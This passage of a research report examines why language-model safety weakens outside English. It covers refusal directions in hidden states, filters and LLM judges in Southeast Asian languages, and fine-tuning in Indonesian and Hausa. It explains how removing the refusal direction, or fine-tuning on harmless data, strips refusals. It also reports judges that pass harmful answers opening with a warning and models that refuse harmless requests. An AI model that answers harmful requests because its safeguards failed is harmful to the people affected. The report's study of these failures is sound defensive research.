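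Even a well-translated request can seem less harmful in another language. The speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with very high τ and judged that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it. US Social Security numbers, for example, have no direct equivalent in some countries. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

### The refusal direction

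Item response theory uses only a model's answers. To see what happens before the answer, researchers look at the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The **refusal direction** is the difference between two averages in this space. Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model and average the hidden states for each group at a chosen layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives an arrow that points from harmless to harmful:

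r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from a model's hidden states largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Their work was in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended it to 14 languages by machine-translating the same harmful and harmless requests into each. They first measured compliance, the share of harmful requests a model went along with. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. The figures were 9.6% and 74.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.4% and 56.6% for Gemma 2 9B. The team did not count Yoruba as "safety-aligned", their term for a language in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

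Removing the English refusal direction sharply raised compliance in every safety-aligned language. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance near or above 90%. Adding a direction instead brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance from 58% to 28%.

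In these models, refusing in German or Thai uses much the same internal signal as refusing in English. According to the researchers, refusals still fail because harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in the model's hidden states outside English. A harmful request in Yoruba may therefore not trigger the refusal signal strongly enough.

The team's measurements support this only in part. They scored how cleanly the two kinds of request separate, and English scored highest in every model. But the score does not predict where refusals will fail. In Llama, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The researchers suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight cluster, which raises the score.

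### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the English direction carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each question, then wrote a second version in the phrasing and cultural setting of their own community.

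For each language, the team calculated an arrow from safe to harmful requests, as in English. The **retained component** is the share of the English arrow that the new one recovers:

retained component = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The measure is 100% if harmful requests in the language move the hidden state as far along the English direction as English ones do. It is zero if the two arrows are at right angles, and negative if the language's arrow points partly the opposite way.

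As an invented example, suppose the English arrow is (10, 0) and the Hausa arrow is (1, 8). The retained component is 10/100, or 10%. Harmful requests in Hausa move the hidden state far from where safe ones put it, but only slightly in the direction linked to refusal in English.

The table gives the results for the literal translations, measured at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
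|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the 12 pairs of model and language retained less than 10% of the English direction, and six of those figures were negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at 27.3% for literal translations and 27.7% for culturally adapted ones. Cultural adaptation made little difference overall. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models do not use a single representation of harm for both English and the languages they studied.

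### Do the findings conflict?

The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues claim universality only across safety-aligned languages, and warn that it may not extend to languages with extremely little data. They tested only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba, and none of the four in LoDNA, so their remark that the effect seems independent of resource level goes further than their evidence.

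The teams also calculated each language's refusal direction from different sets of requests. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, because they were asking whether refusals work the same way across languages when they happen. Oppong and colleagues kept all the harmful requests to see whether these move the model towards refusing at all. A model could use the English direction for the few requests it refuses in another language, even if most harmful requests in that language barely activate that direction.

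A third study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), repeated the earlier experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut this to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The direction therefore carries over to different degrees, and Belarusian behaved much more like English than the other two languages did.

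Ivanova also concludes that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusals in any language. The figures for Tajik are less clear-cut, since removing its direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. So a direction taken from a language in which the model almost never refuses can still contain part of the shared signal.

One remaining conflict concerns the same models and languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili and Amharic, along with Gemma 2 9B and 21 other languages. They derived a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far it lay along that direction. In all six low-resource languages, the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones far better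 than chance.

By contrast, Oppong and colleagues' negative figures for Amharic imply that harmful requests lie, on average, further back along the English direction than safe ones. The choice of layer could matter in some cases, since Ivanova found that the signal was strongest several layers later for Bashkir than for English, and earlier for Tajik. But for Qwen the two teams measured at layers 15 and 16, so the layer probably does not explain their disagreement there.

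The choice of safe requests is a more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same safe requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their safe examples from a different dataset for English than for the African languages, and the Twi examples came from a collection of translated text. The arrows Oppong and colleagues measured therefore also reflect differences in subject and style, which could hide a harm signal that the languages share. Repeating the LoDNA measurements with matched safe requests would test this.

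The same problem affects a supporting result from Oppong and colleagues, who found that the arrows for literal and culturally adapted requests were almost parallel. They calculated both arrows from the same set of safe examples, which accounts for some of the similarity.

The retained component also doesn't reliably indicate how often a model refuses. Oppong and colleagues estimate that the models had about a 1% chance of producing a standard refusal phrase, but a model can refuse with other wording. When Aziz and colleagues generated full answers to a different set of harmful requests, Llama refused 39% in Swahili and 10% in Amharic. Qwen refused 23% in Swahili and 4% in Amharic, although its retained component was about −1% in both languages.

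### Recognising harm without refusing

According to Aziz and colleagues, the main problem is that models detect harm in low-resource languages but often do not refuse. Harmful requests in these languages still score higher than harmless ones, but they score lower than in English, and many are below the level at which the model refuses. Across the three models, 87.9% of harmful requests were refused in high-resource languages, compared with 43.9% in low-resource ones.

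*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a larger model built for Indian languages. In the model's middle layers, the direction for harm is nearly the same in English and the Indian languages (cosine about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The change that produces the refusal comes later, is at right angles to the harm direction, and builds up as the model writes its answer. A single measurement taken before the answer begins could miss this change.

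If a model's hidden states already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, improving its refusals may take little data. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on hidden states from high-resource languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. When the classifier judged a request harmful, the system strengthened the harm signal; otherwise, it removed the signal. Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. Generating answers took at most about 2% longer.

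A local group that runs an open-weight model could use this method, since it needs only 64 examples and no retraining. An app maker on a developer's API could not, because they have no access to the model's hidden states. A third of harmful requests still got through. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labeled nearly all of these as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged about two thirds of them, but the model answered anyway.

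### From small models to frontier models

The LoDNA measurements come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the other multilingual hidden-state results above come from models with 14 billion or fewer. These results apply most directly to local groups, which often build on Llama, Qwen or Gemma and can weaken refusals further by fine-tuning.

For closed frontier models, these results are hypotheses that still need testing. Aziz and colleagues warn that such models may use different mechanisms. Training also matters, not just size. Gemma 2 9B refused 70% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, refused 33%. A frontier model trained on more Yoruba text, or on refusals in Yoruba, might not have this weakness.

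The Stanford study offers indirect evidence about closed models. On MultiJail, models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others too, as they would if they shared one refusal mechanism. But training a model to be cautious about everything would produce the same pattern, and the evidence on XSafety was weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could check directly by running the hidden-state measurements on their own models in Hausa or Yoruba.

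### Reward models and the training gap

The reward model may be one reason refusals do not carry over to other languages. This separate model scores answers during reinforcement learning so that people do not have to judge each one. Researchers test it on pairs of answers, checking whether it gives the higher score to the one that people judged better. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

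Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies and report that reward models are 63–66% accurate in high-resource languages but only 49–50% in low-resource ones. They argue that if a reward model's scores are no better than chance, reinforcement learning cannot teach a model which answers to avoid, so safety has to be taught earlier, while the model is learning from general text.

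The reviewers acknowledge that this finding comes mainly from one study, *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), and needs replication in more languages. Their review opens by citing that study for a claim about GPT-5's answers in Javanese, but later describes the study as one of GPT-4.

Shen and colleagues found that safety training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, while training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. According to figures that Lucas and colleagues take from that work, Llama 2 gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource languages (77%) and low-resource ones (80%) before safety training. In Meta's chat-trained version, the rates were 36% and 57%, so the gap appeared during safety training.

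But the same figures count against the stronger claim that training after the fact is ineffective, because harmful answers in low-resource languages still fell by 23 percentage points. Some of what the chat model learned therefore carried over, which fits the evidence that languages partly share a refusal direction. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence about the reward models that frontier developers use now.

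Lucas and colleagues say their explanation would be refuted if a reward model trained only on high-resource languages scored just as well in low-resource ones. Developers could run that test on their own reward models and publish the accuracy for each language.

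## Content filters and automated graders outside English

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Burmese, a content filter can still block the request or the answer. But most filters are language models designed mainly for English. Researchers testing safeguards also use language models, known as LLM judges, to grade answers, and these judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

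### How a filter decides

To train a filter, a developer collects prompts and responses, labels each one safe or unsafe, and fine-tunes a language model to give the right label. The filter then gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the message is unsafe. The operator chooses a threshold, commonly 0.5, and the software flags every message that scores above it. A message that scores 0.3 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.1. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

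Harmful messages are usually a small share of traffic, so most of the messages a filter flags can be false alarms. The table compares two invented filters on 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful messages caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of harmless messages flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 |
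| Total to review | 1,089 | 5,055 |
| Working days at 200 reviews a day | about 5 | about 25 |

If the 100,000 messages arrived over a month, one reviewer would need about a week to check the messages flagged by the stronger filter. With the weaker filter, the same reviewer would fall further behind every month, and 40 harmful messages would go unflagged. The company could block flagged messages without reviewing them, but that would stop about 5,000 harmless messages along with 60 harmful ones.

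### Filters tested in Southeast Asian languages

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested 20 models as filters, along with four commercial filtering services. Their benchmark covers English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and has three parts:

- **Translated items.** The team took 600 prompts and responses from three English safety test sets and ran them through Google's translation system. Speakers of each language then corrected the results.
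- **Natively written prompts.** Native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures, in their own language and in English.
- **Local taboos.** The team listed things people should not do in each country and used templates to turn them into English requests for instructions or misleading content. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and translators put both into the local language.

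The main measure combines a filter's precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that it flags) across all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 100. One that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of test items that are harmful, which is about 58 for the translated prompts. The table gives results for those prompts, along with each filter's false-alarm rate at its working threshold.

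| Filter | English | Thai | Tamil | Burmese | False alarms, English | False alarms, Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 93.9 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 92.6 | 89.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 9.2% | 36.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 86.0 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 75.4 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (0.5B) | 91.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 56.7 | 32.7% | 13.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 83.1 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 5.2% | 0.0% |
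| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 69.3 | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 65.2 | 16.3% | 17.5% |

Burmese and Tamil were the hardest languages overall, while Thai scores were often close to English ones. The filters failed in different ways. For example, OpenAI's service flagged none of the 600 Burmese prompts, although about 350 of them were harmful. Its false-alarm rate in Burmese was therefore zero, and a company that tracked only that rate would miss the failure. The service's published scores imply that it caught about 54% of the harmful prompts in English, 36% in Thai and 12% in Tamil.

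Llama Guard 4 had the opposite problem. It caught about 65% of harmful prompts in Burmese, not far below its 70% in English, but its false-alarm rate was four times as high. It also did worse in Tamil and Burmese than the older Llama Guard 3, so upgrading could leave users of those languages with less protection.

In Burmese, the smallest filter in the table, PolyGuard-Qwen, did no better than guessing. This matters because local groups with little computing power have the most reason to choose a small filter. When the team instructed GPT-4o to act as a filter, it did best on the translated prompts, scoring 94.9 in English and an average of 92.3 in the other languages.

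#### Native writing and local norms

In this study, scores fell from English to the other languages by an average of 5.7 points on translated prompts and 6.1 on natively written ones. The gaps were nearly the same, although benchmark builders often argue that translated tests miss problems that native speakers would find. Many filters scored higher on the native prompts, probably because their intent was clear. But people had edited the translations, so the result does not show that tests using raw machine translation are reliable.

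Average scores were about 36 points lower on the prompts about local taboos than on the translated prompts, both in English and in the regional languages. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that filters lack knowledge of local norms. But some of the drop comes from the measure used. The published false-alarm rates imply that only about 22% of the taboo prompts counted as harmful, compared with about 58% of the translated ones, so even random guessing would score much lower. For Myanmar, just 8 of 215 prompts counted as harmful, too few for a reliable score.

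People also disagreed about these items. Four annotators voted on each one, and the team labelled it "sensitive" if there was no clear majority. In Thailand, for example, annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe. When scoring the filters, the team counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. The three filters the team examined closely rarely gave sensitive items an intermediate score, so an operator could not use the scores to pick out doubtful cases for human review.

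#### Cheap adjustments

Changing the threshold takes almost no effort. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma best balanced precision and recall at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. But more than half of the translated test prompts were harmful. In a service where one message in a thousand is harmful, the same threshold could produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle, so a deployer needs labelled examples from its own traffic to choose a sensible setting.

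The team also tried telling general-purpose models to consider the norms of the relevant country. On taboo prompts in regional languages, this raised the score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a model trained on large amounts of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points. It lowered Llama 3.3's score by 2.7 points and GPT-4o's by 1.5. Such an instruction seems to help only if the model has already learned something about the culture.

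### A filter built for the region

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) presents a more expensive remedy, a family of filters with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters trained for the same eight languages. The team could not find enough local safety data, so they had language models generate it. One model wrote guidelines for a topic, and another used them to write prompts in the voices of different people, such as a local teenager or a foreign visitor. Four models wrote the responses.

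A model then assessed each item ten times, choosing among five severity levels from safe (0) to harmful (1). The average became the item's harmfulness score. In an invented example, five assessments of 0.5, three of 0.75 and two of 1 give:

(5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.675

The team labelled items above 0.66 harmful, those below 0.33 safe, and the rest sensitive. This item would narrowly count as harmful. Repeating the assessment captures some uncertainty that a single answer would miss, but it is far too slow for checking live messages.

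After removing unsuitable and repetitive items, the team had 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers reviewed 100 examples each. They judged about 80% to be good and another 12% to have the right label but awkward wording. The remaining 8% had poor writing and unreliable labels. Most of these were in Burmese, where the generated text sometimes slipped into Thai or English.

Burmese performance still improved. On the translated prompts, the 12-billion-parameter version of SEA-Guard scored 92.1 in Burmese and 95.9 in English. The best existing filter in the comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, scored 88.7 and 94.8. SEA-Guard scored higher on natively written Burmese prompts, at 98.8, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. OpenAI's service flagged none of those prompts either.

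The gain on local taboos is less certain. In the main results, SEA-Guard scores 61.7 on these prompts in regional languages, just ahead of the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma at 59.4. But SEA-Guard's separate country results average 59.5, which would leave it almost no lead. The same team built the filter and the benchmark, although SEA-Guard also led in regional languages on SEALS, a machine-translated test from another group, scoring 96.9 to Qwen3Guard's 94.4.

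False alarms are the larger practical problem. The 12-billion-parameter version flagged about 30% of the safe translated prompts in both English and Burmese, compared with 11–12% for Llama Guard 3. It also flagged about half of the taboo prompts in regional languages that counted as safe, though this group included the sensitive prompts. Ordinary messages are probably easier to classify than test prompts, so false-alarm rates in a real service should be lower. A deployer could also raise the threshold for flagging, but the filter would then miss more harmful messages.

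SEA-Guard does not cover Khmer or Lao because the team found no benchmarks for testing filters in those languages. The team also chose not to build a version with fewer than 4 billion parameters because it considered filters that small unreliable.

### When a model grades the answers

Human graders are expensive, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found when it ran a red-teaming challenge in late 2024. Red teamers deliberately look for ways a system can fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four models in person for cultural bias while writing as ordinary users, and over 300 people took part online. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 in-person submissions as real failures. Of the accepted submissions, 69.4% were in regional languages and the rest were in English. These percentages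 don't show how often the models failed in each language, because they don't account for how many attempts the experts made in each. IMDA notes that the experts' language skills also affected the result.

IMDA has since looked for ways to automate such tests. A later exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with government bodies from eight other countries and regions, checked whether an LLM judge could replace human graders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A third model and people who knew the language both judged whether each answer was acceptable.

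The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on no more than 5% in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay. The amount of text available in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will perform, since Japanese had the highest disagreement rate and Kiswahili one of the lowest.

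The automated judge and the human graders disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge tended to accept. For Cantonese, the Canadian graders also found that it accepted encouragement of harmful ideas as long as the answer gave no detailed steps. Automated scores would therefore probably have made the two models look safer than they were. The possible error is also large. The disagreement over Japanese answers was greater than the gap between the models' results in English and in other languages, which was at most about 10 to 15 percentage points.

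Some of the variation may come from the human graders. Each country graded its own languages, usually with only a few people, and graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same item again. The mix of prompts also differed by language. Outside English, jailbreaking caused the most disagreement wherever it was tested, but the Cantonese set had no jailbreaking prompts. Local law mattered as well. The Canadian graders pointed out that a copyright test involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the poem is out of copyright.

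*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of Singlish, Malay and Tamil, is more favourable to LLM judges. It found that they agreed closely with humans on a sample of answers, which matches the joint exercise's result for Malay. A judge may also find toxic language easier to recognise than a harmful answer that begins with a warning. When the government testers moved on to AI agents, they used two judges instead of one and translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

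### Finding out which part failed

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) recommends validating LLM judges separately for each language and culture. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It also advises testers to report how often graders disagreed and to break results down by language and type of harm instead of giving a single score.

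The Forum adds that it is still unclear whether safety declines outside English because of the model, the filter or both. Testers therefore need to examine the model and the finished product separately before choosing a remedy. Suppose a health app in Hausa gives harmful answers to 30 of 100 test requests. If the model alone gives 32 harmful answers on the same requests, the filter is stopping almost nothing and needs to be adjusted or replaced. If the model alone gives 90, the filter is stopping two thirds of the harmful answers, and the model's refusals need the most work.

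A group that runs an open-weight model can make this comparison by turning off its filter in a test environment. An app maker on a developer's API usually cannot turn off the developer's filters, so it sees only the combined result and needs the developer's help to find the cause. In either case, someone who reads Hausa should check a sample of the answers first, in case the judge counted harmful answers with a warning at the top as safe.

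## Local fine-tunes for Indonesian and Hausa

Groups that want a model in their own language usually fine-tune an open-weight one such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, and Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when all the training data is harmless. Researchers have since studied why it happens, how often it occurs in published models, and what a small team can do about it.

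### Why harmless training weakens refusals

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows how often Llama answered harmful English requests after fine-tuning, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%.

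| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful-response rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Qwen's harmful-response rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Training Llama on 10,000 refusals brought its rate down to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6%. Even when the harmless examples were those that conflicted least with refusals, the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

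To find where refusals fail, the researchers looked at each layer's hidden state just before the model wrote its first word. They converted the state into scores for possible first words and calculated a margin:

margin = highest score for a refusal word − highest score for a compliance word

In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive in the last layers, so the model refused. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safety-trained model into the damaged one restored 97% of the original margin. The damaged model had kept the information behind its refusals but no longer used it. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that detected harm in low-resource languages but did not refuse.

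The team also measured "sharpness", meaning how much a small change in the weights can alter the probability of a given answer. In the final layer, the 100 harmless examples raised sharpness by a factor of about 11 for refusals, but by a factor of only 1.2 for answers to science questions. Small weight changes there can therefore disrupt refusals while leaving most knowledge intact.

Because the information survives, repair can be quick. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 did the same after the 5,000-example runs.

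Llama's MMLU score after 5,000 examples was close to what guessing would produce, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. Their settings for full fine-tuning were evidently aggressive, and a model trained with milder settings might keep more of its refusals. The LoRA results are a better guide to what a careful team could expect. They show little damage with small datasets and a serious problem in Llama with larger ones, though Qwen's rate after 5,000 examples was only 9.1%. Teaching a model a new language is likely to take far more than 5,000 examples.

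All of these tests were in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites one in which fine-tuning on harmless data in a new language, or even an invented one, weakened refusals.

### Ten models tested in Indonesian

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and the regional languages Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. SahabatAI is a model for Indonesia, while Sailor2, SeaLLMs and SEA-LION are for Southeast Asia as a whole.

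The team translated English safety questions, and a native speaker corrected them and replaced foreign names and institutions with Indonesian ones. The team also wrote questions on local subjects, such as ethnic stereotypes, separatism, religion and misreadings of Pancasila, the state ideology, and had a language model generate more. They asked each model the same 500 questions in each language variety, leaving out languages the model does not support. GPT-4o graded the answers with a short list of yes-or-no questions, and a single "yes" meant an answer was counted as unsafe.

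| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | – |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% | – |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 4.8% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 19.8% | – | – | – |
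| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.0% | 18.2% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.4% | 13.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |

"Unsafe" is broader here than in the tests of harmful requests described earlier. For example, an answer counts as unsafe if it presents a supernatural claim without explaining that science has not confirmed it, or if it covers a topic better left to a doctor or lawyer. The percentages can be compared between these models, but not with results from MultiJail or AdvBench.

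SahabatAI and SEA-LION were much less safe in Javanese and Sundanese than in formal Indonesian. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses hardly changed in those two languages but doubled in Minangkabau. Sailor2's rate was high in every language tested, and highest in formal Indonesian.

#### Were the local models less safe than their bases?

Local training did not necessarily cause a high rate, because the original model may have been just as unsafe. For three of the four regional models, the table also includes a likely related model.

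SahabatAI, which builds on Gemma 2 9B, gave unsafe answers about three times as often as Google's own chat version of Gemma in formal Indonesian and four times as often in colloquial Indonesian. It was also less safe than some other models. Judging by its full name, its makers continued Gemma's general training before teaching it to follow instructions. If they started from the raw model rather than the chat version, they did not remove Google's refusal training, because the raw model never had it.

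Sailor2 8B is Qwen2.5 7B, expanded and trained further on Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe answers to 40.2% of the questions in formal Indonesian, compared with 15.0% for Qwen's own chat version, and to 32.8% in colloquial Indonesian, compared with 18.2%. As with SahabatAI, local training may have weakened the refusals, or the makers may have started from a base model that hadn't been trained to refuse.

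SEA-LION's result appears to be the opposite. Azmi and colleagues list the version they tested as an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama, and it was safer than Llama 3.1 8B in both kinds of Indonesian. But in their results they label it a 9-billion-parameter model. If that label is right, the base was probably Gemma 2, and SEA-LION would be less safe than its base.

SeaLLMs v3 builds on Qwen2, an older generation that the researchers did not test, so its results can be compared only with those of other models, not with its own base model. In formal and colloquial Indonesian, it was safer than Llama, both Qwen2.5 models and GPT-4o, while Sailor2, another regional model, was the least safe of the ten. A regional focus alone is therefore a poor guide to a model's safety. The study also cannot show how local training affected safety in Javanese or Sundanese, because the researchers did not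 test Gemma, Llama or Qwen in those languages.

#### Fine-tuning the models to be safer

Azmi and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune Sailor2 on 2,014 other questions in formal Indonesian, each with a safe answer that GPT-4o had written. The share of unsafe answers fell from 40.2% to 7.0% in formal Indonesian and from 32.8% to 5.8% in colloquial Indonesian. It also fell to 9.0% in both Javanese and Sundanese, although the training data contained neither language. On six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning, no score dropped by more than 0.9 percentage points.

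The team later repeated the training on SEA-LION and SeaLLMs, with smaller gains. SEA-LION's rate in Sundanese fell from 25.8% to 14.2%. For SeaLLMs, the rate in Javanese halved to 7.0%, but the change in formal Indonesian was not statistically significant. SEA-LION had the largest loss on the ability tests, at 2.8 points.

The training worked best on requests that the model should simply refuse. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2's unsafe answers about malicious uses fell from 39 to 1, but its unsafe answers involving misinformation fell only from 33 to 15. A model may need better knowledge to correct a false belief, and training it to refuse doesn't provide that knowledge.

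A more serious gap is that all the study's safety questions call for caution, so a model that refused everything would get an excellent score. The ability tests would not reveal this problem, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still refuse a user's ordinary question about religion or health. Anyone who reuses the method should add harmless questions on the same subjects to the safety test.

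### What refusal rates hide in Hausa

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with the review, describes an experiment in Hausa. The researchers machine-translated 10,000 English examples, each with a request, a preferred answer and a worse one. People then corrected 3,000 of the translations, including some where they had to restore harmful meaning that machine translation had softened.

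The team used this data to train Qwen2.5 7B with two methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the worse one. The team applied it after SFT.

Google's Gemini graded each version's answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The helpfulness score gives half credit for partly helpful answers. The fluency score covers the answers to harmful requests and gives half credit for medium quality.

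| Version | Harmful requests "refused" | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

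The original model appears perfectly safe, but it could barely write Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that it avoided harmful answers mainly because it could not produce useful ones. The judge, Gemini, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the team counted every safe answer as a refusal. Several of the printed answers are marked "no refusal", including one that responds to a question about theft by rambling about the shop. The 100% figures therefore mean that Gemini labelled no answer unsafe, which is much weaker evidence of safety than 500 proper refusals would be.

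#### The trade-off between the methods

SFT made the answers more fluent but also made the model refuse many harmless requests. Increasing the training set from 3,000 to 10,000 examples reduced wrongful refusals from 40.5% to 24.5% and improved both helpfulness and fluency, even though the extra 7,000 examples were uncorrected machine translations.

DPO cut wrongful refusals to 11.0%, but fluency collapsed, and the extra examples made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that these examples taught DPO little because both answers in each pair were safe. They attribute the loss of fluency to what DPO rewards, which its formula makes clear:

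loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

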